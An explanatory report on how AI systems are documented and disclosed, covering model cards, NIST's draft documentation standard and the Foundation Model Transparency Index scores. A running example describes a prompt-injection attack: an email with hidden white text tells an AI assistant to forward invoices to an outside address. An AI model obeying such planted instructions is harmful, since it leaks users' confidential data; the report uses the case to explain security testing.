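# Standardised disclosure of AI system characteristics: transparency, robustness, security and safety

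## What is disclosed about an AI system, to whom and for what purpose

AI disclosure means telling people outside a company about the AI systems it makes or sells, including what a system is for, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Companies publish some of this information on their websites, give some to business customers and file some with governments. Much of this disclosure began voluntarily among AI developers, and the European Union and California have since made parts of it a legal requirement.

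Other industries have had to disclose information about their products and finances for far longer. In the United States, Congress required accurate ingredient labels on food in 1906, and in 1933 and 1934 it required companies that sell shares to the public to report their earnings and liabilities, as Fung, Weil and colleagues recount in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004). The reasoning was that sellers know things about their products that buyers do not, and often have good reason to withhold them. A disclosure rule can require a factory to report its emissions but, unlike a pollution limit, does not require it to cut them. Any cuts depend on the pressure the report produces.

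In their research review *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) ranked disclosure rules "among the most ubiquitous and least controversial elements of public policy". These rules have since become more controversial. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in May 2026 to let companies report to investors twice a year instead of four times, and to withdraw climate disclosure rules it had adopted two years earlier.

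### Model and system

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows. The word "model" refers only to the trained component, which consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers called parameters. Suppose a software firm rents access to a language model and builds an email assistant on it. The firm adds a connection to the mailbox, standing instructions about tone, a filter for certain content, a button in the mail program and a permission to send messages. The AI system is the model together with these additions, so removing the permission to send changes the system even though the model stays the same.

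European law makes the same distinction between a model and a system. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. On this basis, the European Commission treats AI agents (a loose term for AI products that carry out tasks with some independence) as systems, because they usually have some kind of interface.

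The distinction between models and systems matters because laws such as the AI Act seek to give model providers and system providers different duties, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out. A provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. In the example, the developer of the language model is the model provider and the software firm is the system provider. An accounting practice that gives the assistant to its staff is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers.

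A model's test results do not carry over well to systems built on it. In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) warn that components can behave differently when combined, and that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning (further training for a particular job). They advise firms that build on someone else's model to run their own safety tests. For example, testing a model alone cannot show whether an email assistant built on it will forward the wrong attachment, because the model has no access to attachments until it is part of the assistant.

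### Four properties that come apart

Transparency is the degree to which people outside the provider can find out how a system works, how the provider built it and how it fails. It differs from documentation because, as Winecoff and Bogen note, a company can keep complete internal records and show them to nobody, or publish a document that omits the most relevant details.

NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international definition of robustness, under which a robust system keeps performing about as well when conditions change. For AI, those conditions include unusual, altered and hostile inputs. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* gives NIST's definitions of security and safety. A secure system keeps information confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. A safe system does not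 endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

The email assistant shows good robustness if it summarises long threads correctly even when they are full of typing errors or switch into Portuguese halfway. It shows bad security if a stranger sends a message with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. If 12 of 100 such messages work, the attack success rate is 12%.

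The software firm adds a filter that stops all of them. A nurse at a clinic then asks the assistant to draft a reply to a patient about a prescription, and the draft gives ten times the right dose. The assistant is unsafe for that use, even though no one attacked it and nothing leaked. Transparency also varies separately, since the firm could publish every one of these failures and still have a poor product, or publish nothing about an excellent one.

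These properties overlap. The message with the white text tests robustness when we check whether the summary is still correct, and security when we check whether the invoices are leaked. The properties can also conflict. Publishing the exact rules of the filter helps careful customers but also helps attackers. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a framework that the institute is now revising, accordingly treats trustworthiness as a balance of such characteristics for each system.

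### Three readers, three decisions

The assistant's user has to decide whether to connect a mailbox to it and how carefully to check its drafts. Most users will spend a minute or two on this. Even people with more time struggle with technical documents. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which non-technical professionals used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose.

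The deployer decides whether to buy the product, which permissions to switch on and what to test before staff start using it. To make these decisions, it needs to know which uses the provider advises against, the conditions of each reported test and the known weak points. It often cannot contact the people who trained the model, so the disclosure document may be its only source for this information.

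A regulator decides whether a company has obeyed the law, and whether to investigate or order a change. It may need information that should not be published, such as the details of a security flaw. The AI Act requires technical documentation of this sort for "high-risk" systems, which are those used in ways the law lists as sensitive. The EU has postponed the requirements for most of these systems to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

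No single document serves all three well. Technical reports, such as those on the models Llama 2 and GPT-4, can run past 50 pages, which suits few readers other than researchers. Sometimes intermediaries interpret the disclosed information for others. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, describe how community groups and economists used American banks' mortgage data, which hardly any borrower would have read, to show racial discrimination in lending.

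### Four forms of disclosure

Free text is the least structured type of disclosure. If a provider writes that it "tested the assistant extensively against malicious emails", a reader can do little with the claim except decide whether to believe it. However, free text does let providers include unusual, specific warnings that no form has a field for.

When every provider has to answer the same questions on a fixed form, missing answers are visible. Model cards, short structured documents about a model's purpose, test results and limits, are an attempt at such a form. But people don't always fill in forms properly. Winecoff and Bogen found studies in which AI practitioners copied answers from another system's documentation, or left questions blank instead of finding out the answers.

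Measured numbers, such as the 12% above, can be compared if everyone ran the same test. NIST advises developers to always pair accuracy figures with a realistic, clearly defined test set and details of the method. Attack success rates need the same details, because a 12% success rate for clumsy attacks may be worse than 40% for expert ones. Publishing a number also draws attention to what it measures. American factories report their toxic releases in pounds. Journalists treated the pounds as a ranking of danger and named the "worst" polluters, which encouraged companies to manage total pounds even though toxicity and exposure were closer to the health risk.

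Disclosure can also take the form of a summary grade, such as a letter or a number of stars. Loewenstein and colleagues cite American and foreign studies in which people understood such categories better and faster than a continuous scale. But a grade depends on someone else's decision about what counts. Whoever grades the email assistant would have to weigh leaked invoices against a wrong dose, and a bank and a clinic would weigh them differently. Fung and colleagues think a simple grade works where experts agree and most readers want the same thing, but can confuse people where knowledge is changing quickly or uses differ widely. AI currently fits the second description fairly well. Fung and colleagues also insist that readers have access to the details behind a grade.

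### The action cycle

The best-known account of how disclosure changes a product comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed the Transparency Policy Project at Harvard. They call it the action cycle. It has six steps, and for the email assistant they would run like this:

1. A legislature requires providers of email assistants to publish how often planted instructions succeed against them.
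2. The providers run the test and publish the figures.
3. An office manager who is choosing an assistant sees the figures, understands them and gives them some weight.
4. The manager buys the assistant with the lower figure.
5. The provider of the other assistant sees its sales fall and works out why.
6. That provider fixes the weakness.

Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have effects from policies that are effective. If the provider at step 6 trains its assistant to resist only the test messages, the policy has had an effect but has not made the mailboxes safer.

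The cycle can break at any step after the first. At step 2, the disclosure may be misleading. Some companies achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it. At step 3, readers may not understand the disclosure. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the content of the safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals. At step 4, readers may understand but have no alternative, like a worker who cannot easily change jobs or an employee whose firm has already chosen the email assistant. Late disclosure can also leave readers without a choice. American employers must give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, but by then they have long since made the decision.

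The later steps depend on the company. At step 5 it may misread the signal and blame a competitor's advertising for a fall in sales. At step 6 it may be slow to respond, as with carmakers, whose design cycle often takes three to four years. It may also find it cheaper to improve the figure than the product. For example, hospitals that must report death rates can lower them by avoiding the sickest patients.

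*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) argues that disclosure guards against these failures when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both sides. Readers must find the information worth having, receive it when and where they make the choice, and understand it. Companies must find their customers' reactions equally relevant and legible. This condition is hard to meet. The 2007 book covers eighteen policies, evaluates eight American ones in detail, and rates only two of those eight, corporate financial reporting and restaurant hygiene grades, as highly embedded on both sides. The eight were also mature, well-studied policies, so the average disclosure rule probably does worse.

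### Routes that need no public reader

Companies sometimes change before any reader has reacted to what they disclose. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said the requirement had made them look at the total for the first time.

Loewenstein and colleagues call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They cite energy labels on appliances, which had a fairly weak influence on buyers and a much stronger one on manufacturers. In Europe, so many products reached an A rating that regulators had to add A+ and A++. They suspect that sellers overestimate how many people look at what they disclose, and wonder whether the effect will last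 once sellers find out.

Writing the document may also improve the work inside an AI company, because an engineer who has to fill in "known failures" has to look for them. Winecoff and Bogen found one study in which the writing helped teams to identify and discuss trade-offs in a system's design, but they call the evidence mixed. Only eight of the 37 documentation schemes they reviewed came with empirical evidence to guide them. Some practitioners are reluctant to record harms, perhaps because the record could become a legal or public relations problem. Disclosure can also make conduct worse. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers with a conflict of interest did better, and the people they advised did worse, when the advisers had to disclose the conflict. The proposed explanation is that an adviser who has given a warning feels less obliged to be fair.

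The other route is legal. Once a company has published a promise, an authority with the necessary power can hold the company to it. California's SB 53 is based on this idea. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, favours this route over the action cycle. It concludes from case studies that persuasion and market pressure do not drive environmental improvement, and that disclosure rules with a legal mechanism show the most promise. The mortgage data fit that conclusion, since banks watched their lending figures most closely when they wanted to merge, because regulators used the figures in deciding whether to approve. Market pressure may be unusually weak for environmental reports, though, because the people who live near a factory are seldom its customers, whereas a deployer of AI is a customer and can refuse to sign the contract.

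### Why the format matters

All these routes work better when disclosures are comparable. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of an accountability report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is an early official statement of this view for AI. The agency judged standard, regular disclosure to be more useful for accountability than disclosure in whatever form the company prefers.

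NTIA's examples date from 2023. Meta's model card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. The card for Llama 2 mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and how the company had built the dataset, while the BigScience project published a detailed card on the data behind its model BLOOMZ. Readers cannot compare the models from these documents, and NTIA added that they cannot easily tell whether a gap means that the company is hiding something or that it does not know.

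Direct evidence that comparable information changes decisions is limited. Loewenstein and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which older Americans received a letter comparing what Medicare drug plans would cost them personally. Of those who got the letter, 28% switched plans, against 17% in the comparison group, and their predicted costs fell by about $100 a year on average. Because the letter was both personal and comparative, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

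Standard forms also miss details that matter more in some fields than in others. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the origin of data matters a great deal for hospital records, because patients differ between hospitals, but much less for code snippets. One solution they suggest is a common template that each field adapts to its own risks.

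## Model cards: from a research template to a draft standard

The model card is the best-known template for describing an AI model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a one- or two-page record that developers would publish with each trained model. Developers have since published tens of thousands of model cards but have often left the most useful parts blank. NIST hopes to turn the idea into an international standard and released a first full draft in July 2026.

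### The early templates

Two related templates date from the year before. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, first circulated in 2018 and adapts an idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. The datasheet is a list of questions about why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses suit it and who maintains it.

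Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM proposed *FactSheets* (2018), modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer declares that its product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, because a service may combine several models trained on different data, and its customers deal only with the combination. NIST and its critics are still arguing about whether to document models or whole products.

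The original model card has nine sections:

- **Model details:** who built the model, when, which version it is, and under what licence.
- **Intended use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
- **Factors:** the groups of people, instruments and conditions for which performance might vary.
- **Metrics:** the measures the developer chose, and why.
- **Evaluation data:** the data used to test the model.
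- **Training data:** the data used to build it, as far as the developer can share this.
- **Quantitative analyses:** the test results, broken down by the factors above.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, risks and possible harms.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know.

Results need to be broken down by group because a single accuracy figure can hide a group for whom the model hardly works. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate among the three was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Suppose a developer tests such a program on 1,000 photographs, only 50 of which show darker-skinned women. If it gets 17 of those 50 wrong and 8 of the other 950, the overall error rate is only 2.5%, although the rate for darker-skinned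 women is 34%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted results for each group and for combinations of groups, since a program can have acceptable error rates for women and for darker-skinned people but a very high one for darker-skinned women.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards. One is for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The program's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. The other card is for Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is. An early version did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. For the email assistant in the previous section, the groups might be languages, since an office that works in Portuguese learns little from an error rate averaged over all languages.

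A model card is a self-declaration, so it depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results.

### What developers fill in

Most of the evidence on model cards in use comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, with the card as each model's front page. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers had filled in the training section in about 74% of cards, the limitations section in about 17% and the evaluation section in about 15%. They filled in the environmental impact section least often, in about 2%. This may be partly because Hugging Face's training software can add training details to a card automatically, whereas finding a model's limits takes extra work.

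The same researchers wrote and added detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very thin one, then tracked weekly downloads, which rose moderately. This is some evidence for the third and fourth steps of the action cycle, in which readers notice a disclosure and act on it. It does not show whether the extra users had picked a model that suited them, or whether any developer improved a model as a result.

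*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. Anyone comparing evaluation results across these cards, by hand or with software, first has to work out where each developer put them.

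More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability (how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs). The figure for evaluation metrics is far higher than the 15% that Liang and colleagues found. However, the samples differ greatly in size and the researchers classified the contents differently, so the difference is weak evidence that cards have improved.

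Mamirov and colleagues also built an automatic scoring system. Its scale has 100 points, divided among eight sections:

| Section | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risk (such as weapons, cyberattacks and child safety) | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Model data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

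The sections contain smaller items, such as four on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). For each item, a program searches the web for relevant documents. Three language models then independently label the disclosure "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The 50 models together lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points per model, or 200 in total, so the models lost about three-quarters of the available points on deception.

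These scores measure how much a provider has published, not how safe its models are. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human graders, and a provider loses points if the search misses a document. The weights are also a matter of judgement. The model's architecture is worth four points, while the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are worth one. Mamirov and colleagues recognise that providers might tailor their documentation to raise their scores, but expect the requirement for detail and comparisons over time to limit this.

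To fix the disorder, they propose publishing a core set of 20 to 30 fields for every important model, in a machine-readable format. NIST's draft standard addresses the same problem.

### NIST's draft standard

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026; NIST AI 300-1) sets out NIST's proposal. It covers any kind of AI model, from a small program that predicts late payments to a large language model, and the datasets used to train or test models. It is meant for public documents, and a company may keep fuller records for its own staff, its business customers or a regulator.

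The draft's wording follows the conventions of international standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, so a model card that doesn't meet it does not conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a provider can ignore and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" states only that something is possible. The standard would be voluntary, so even a "shall" creates no legal duty and applies only to those who claim to follow the standard.

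The draft's base template for models has eight main fields, called root fields, and its base template for datasets has seven. An annex adds a "default profile" for each template, with many more subfields and somewhat stricter requirements. The table shows the status of every root field. "Conditional" means the status applies only in certain circumstances.

| Root field | Model, base template | Model, default profile | Dataset, base template | Dataset, default profile |
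|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended | Optional | Recommended (conditional) |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required (conditional) | Optional | Required (conditional) |
| Design | Optional | Recommended | No such field | No such field |
| Training | Optional | Recommended | No such field | No such field |
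| Composition and provenance | No such field | No such field | Recommended | Required |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended | Optional | Required (conditional) |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended | Optional | Recommended (conditional) |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

A card that only identifies the model would conform to the base template for models. However, the template governs where providers put any other information they choose to include. If a card contains evaluation results, they must appear in the evaluation field or be referred to there, and that field must contain nothing irrelevant. A provider could no longer hide its test results under one of 52 headings and claim conformity.

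### What the default profile adds

Profiles adapt the draft's single template to different contexts, much as Winecoff and Bogen suggested. Anyone may write one for an industry, a type of model or a country. A profile can make optional fields required, but not the reverse. For example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for pictures of galaxies would not. Participants in a session that NIST held with companies in early 2026 supported this approach, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026). They also asked for plain language, filled-in examples and trials outside the technology industry. The July draft has no filled-in examples, though NIST has asked reviewers what kind would help.

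The default profile is a better guide than the base template to what NIST thinks a good model card contains. For evaluation, it recommends that providers describe their methods, identify the test datasets, give the results and state which tests people carried out and which ran automatically. If the tests revealed limits that users might not expect, the provider should report those too. But several of the most useful details are optional:

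- results for separate groups, which were the main point of the 2019 model card;
- the model's robustness;
- tests by outsiders, including who they were and how much access they had;
- the reliability of the results, such as margins of error.

Suppose a company licenses the language model behind the email assistant to other firms. To conform to the default profile, the model's card must identify and briefly describe the model, give the card's version number and set out the licence terms. It must also include any planned date for withdrawing the model and any credits the licence requires. The company can leave the whole evaluation field empty and still conform.

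The dataset profile is stricter. If a dataset has at least one intended task, its provider shall report how well it suits that task. If the dataset is known to contain personal information, the provider shall describe that information. If people have publicly traced harm to the dataset or to similar ones, the provider shall include an analysis of risks, whereas a model provider in the same situation only "should" include one. Amironesei and Dunietz do not explain the difference. It matters less for large language models, because a developer describing its training data inside a model card may relax the dataset requirements when it lacks the information or cannot reveal it. The LLaMA and Llama 2 cards compared in the previous section differed on this kind of information.

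The draft also recommends, but does not require, that providers publish factual and precise information, and the default profile recommends that they describe how they checked the card. Neither version requires an outsider to verify anything, but the draft lets certification schemes build on the standard and treat its recommendations as requirements. A hospital group could similarly refuse to buy any model whose card lacks results by patient group, and point to the exact subfield where it expects to find them. I think the standard would have its largest effect through such buyers, because they could demand more without inventing a form.

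The draft is looser than NIST's first public version. The *Extended Outline* (2025) recommended, but did not require, that providers fill in every field of each template, including evaluation and intended use, which the base template for models now leaves optional. In its comments on the outline, BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, asked for tiered documentation and more protection of confidential business information. Amironesei and Dunietz do not link the change to any particular comment. They say that the base templates have to work in every context, and that profiles can be stricter because an organisation can always choose a different one.

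### Trade-offs

The draft names four trade-offs that providers face:

- **Detail against discretion.** Someone assessing a model that handles personal data would benefit from a full account of its training data, but that account could expose the people in it. Details of test results can also help attackers.
- **Detail against readability and effort.** A long card is harder to understand, and costs more to write and maintain. A provider can publish separate versions for different readers, at the price of yet more work.
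- **Detail against freshness.** The more a card contains, the more there is to correct whenever the model changes.
- **Continuous documentation against workload.** Engineers who take notes throughout development produce better records than those who reconstruct everything at the end, but the note-taking uses up time and complicates their work.

Amironesei and Dunietz leave each organisation to settle these according to its own circumstances and objectives. That is reasonable for effort, which a company can judge better than anyone else, but less satisfactory for deciding what to withhold, because a provider with an embarrassing test result has its own reasons not to disclose it. The draft has no rule for telling that motive apart from a real security concern.

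### Models or whole systems

The draft covers only the trained model. It excludes a filter that checks a language model's answers before users see them, even if the developer always supplies both together. In the email assistant example, the language model's developer can fill in a model card, but the software firm has no template for describing what it added. The 12% attack success rate in the previous section applies to the assistant as a whole, so it does not clearly belong in the model's card.

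NIST originally considered including systems, and the idea drew substantial interest. In the 2025 outline, NIST explained that documenting a system would also mean describing its architecture, the interactions between its models, and its particular goals. Researchers had studied this less and companies had done less of it, so NIST thought it was too early for a standard. The 2026 draft adds that once a model card covers a filter, it is hard to find a principled reason to leave out the next component, and the card soon has to describe the entire product.

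The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the advocacy group that published Winecoff and Bogen's review, objected to the 2025 outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. It pointed to several existing research templates for documenting systems, and asked NIST to acknowledge the subject's importance and commit to working on it later. The 2026 draft leaves systems to "future work", which meets part of that request but sets no date.

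CDT has the better argument about where the risks lie, as the email assistant's leaked invoices showed. NIST's argument about maturity is harder to dismiss, because there are tens of thousands of model cards to learn from, while a few large companies have written most system documentation, and their long system cards differ widely. But Winecoff and Bogen found that the evidence behind model documentation is not strong either, so if NIST waits for solid evidence about system documentation, it will be requiring stronger evidence than it had for models.

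CDT also wanted robustness to cover both hostile attacks and changed conditions. The default profile now covers both, though as an optional item. It has no dedicated field for another CDT request, that providers disclose whether their training and test data overlap, since a model trained on the test questions will score too well.

International standards bodies have already done some work on describing whole systems. ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of transparency for AI systems. It names and defines the information people might need about a system, its context, its models and its datasets, so that providers and buyers in different countries can use the same terms with the same meaning. It does not specify which facts a company must publish. Agreeing on definitions is easier than agreeing on a template, so the standard does not refute NIST's view, but it gives anyone who later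 writes a template for systems definitions to start from. Amironesei and Dunietz have reserved an annex for the relationship between their draft and other ISO/IEC standards but have not yet written it.

### The route to an international standard

NIST calls the document a "zero draft", a proposal it prepares before a standards body takes up the subject. NIST started the project in 2025 because standards bodies work slowly and often lack the range of expertise that AI requires. It gathers comments from anyone and hopes that a thorough proposal will help the formal committees agree sooner.

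The final version will go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a new project, SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, will decide whether to accept it. If SC 42 accepts, its members will negotiate the text under their usual rules, with NIST as one participant among many. They could make evaluation a requirement, weaken the filing rule or change the templates altogether.

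None of that has happened yet. Comments on the July draft were due by 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), and NIST does not appear to have published a revision since.

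## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their main model. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language or image model, that many products can be built on. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the index. It ranks some companies whether or not they cooperate, whereas NIST's draft standard would apply only to providers who choose to follow it.

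The first edition of the index, published in October 2023, gave 10 companies an average score of 37. The second, in May 2024, scored 14 developers, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, scored 13 companies, and the average fell to 40.69. The researchers do not appear to have published an edition in 2026.

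### How a company gets its score

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. The 30 "model" indicators cover its properties, test results, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, including the rules for users, the number of users and how incidents are reported. Each indicator comes with a written criterion and a sample answer that would earn the point. A company earns one point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, the same as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

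For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators for their flagship model. Seven did so. The researchers considered six others too significant to leave out, so they wrote those reports themselves, using only the companies' own publications. An AI agent built on Claude 4 repeated the search. On average, it found extra information for 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found for eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its findings.

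The other companies received no score. Some didn't reply, and several, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Refusing to take part can therefore protect a company from a low score, unless the researchers decide to score it anyway.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to give a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. This stage raised the average score by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a score depends considerably on how much effort the company puts into the process.

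### One indicator, from criterion to score

To earn the point for indicator 50, a company normally has to name the outsiders who tested the model before its release, describe the terms of the testing (for example, who decides whether to publish the results) and disclose any payments.

The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI answered that the US and UK governments' AI institutes had tested the model, and described what each had examined. OpenAI's safety report for o3 also names three private testers: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI scored 0 on this disclosure because it gave neither the terms of the testing nor the payments for it.

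IBM scores 1 on the same indicator in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. IBM answered that it pays two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some of its models before release, and that it has no control over the results. It also gives free early access to two organisations that run public leaderboards. They send their results to IBM privately, and IBM can then keep them off the leaderboard.

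That last arrangement lets IBM hide a poor result, but IBM earned the point partly by disclosing the arrangement. OpenAI's model may well have had more outside testing than IBM's. The scores show only that IBM has told readers who could suppress the results and OpenAI has not. A company can also earn the point by stating that no outsider has tested its model.

### The 2025 results

| Company | Main customers | Report written by | Score | Change since 2024 |
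|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Businesses | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Company | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Both | Researchers | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Both | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Businesses | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | Both | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | Both | Researchers | 32 | New |
| Meta | Consumers | Company | 31 | −29 |
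| Alibaba | Both | Researchers | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Both | Researchers | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | Researchers | 14 | New |
| xAI | Both | Researchers | 14 | New |

Companies disclosed least about training data, earning 15% of the available points for information on its size, languages, subject matter and outside access to it. They earned 25% on how people use the models, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' wider impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training. Only IBM and Writer revealed what their models had cost to build, about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. Scores were much higher for rules on acceptable use (69%) and for safeguards offered to the businesses and developers who build on a model (75%).

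Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk test results when they released the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could be used against the company in court. They similarly explain the silence about training data by pointing to the copyright lawsuits that several developers are fighting. Companies may also withhold computing figures because they see their computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told the researchers that exact figures, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods.

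These incentives don't fully determine what a company does, since IBM earned all 34 upstream points. But IBM's model is small and cheap compared with the leading companies' models, so IBM probably gives away less by describing it. Wan and colleagues found that developers whose models were thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

### Business customers and the crowded middle

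The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 22.5 for the two consumer companies and about 30 for the seven that serve both. All four business-facing companies wrote their own reports, which can include unpublished facts, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote theirs and averaged only 36. The groups are very small, though, and Amazon scored 39 despite selling to businesses.

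Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers ask for more disclosure because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into a product. A person choosing an image generator for fun has little use for a list of licensed datasets. Wan and colleagues' explanation fits the action cycle, in which disclosure works if buyers use it in their decisions. IBM has publicised its score, and Heiko Ludwig, an IBM researcher, summed up the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made".

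The largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took five of the six places from fourth to ninth. All five belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

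The change in scores since 2023 is consistent with their explanation. That year these five companies ranged from 12 (Amazon) to 54 (Meta), a spread of 42 points. By 2025 Amazon had risen, Meta and OpenAI had fallen, and the spread was 15. But the explanation remains a guess about motives, and companies with similar totals can choose to disclose different things. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70.

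### How much of the decline is real

The average fell from 58 to 40.69 mostly because the companies covered changed. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average. The four new companies averaged 21.5, while the five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged more than 60, including the 2024 leader, which scored 85.

Only nine indicators are unchanged from 2024; 55 are new and 36 are adapted from old ones. Several indicators are stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. For many indicators about data, a company now has to name only its five largest sources, and it can sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information.

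Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but left this to the researchers in 2025. Company-written reports scored about twice as high as the researchers' reports in 2025, so the change may have lowered both companies' scores. Mistral's score also fell because the model scored in 2024 was free to download and the one scored in 2025 was not.

Even so, some companies clearly disclosed less than before:

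- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025.
- AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, the computing power it used and its carbon emissions.
- Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2.

These examples are better evidence of a decline than the averages, because they concern the same facts about the same companies. They do not show how large the decline was, and Wan and colleagues give no separate score for the nine unchanged indicators. IBM and Writer improved a great deal under the new questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, mentions the new criteria and companies but does not estimate how much of the fall they explain. A fairer headline would be that disclosure fell sharply at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and changed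 much less at most of the other companies that the researchers had scored before.

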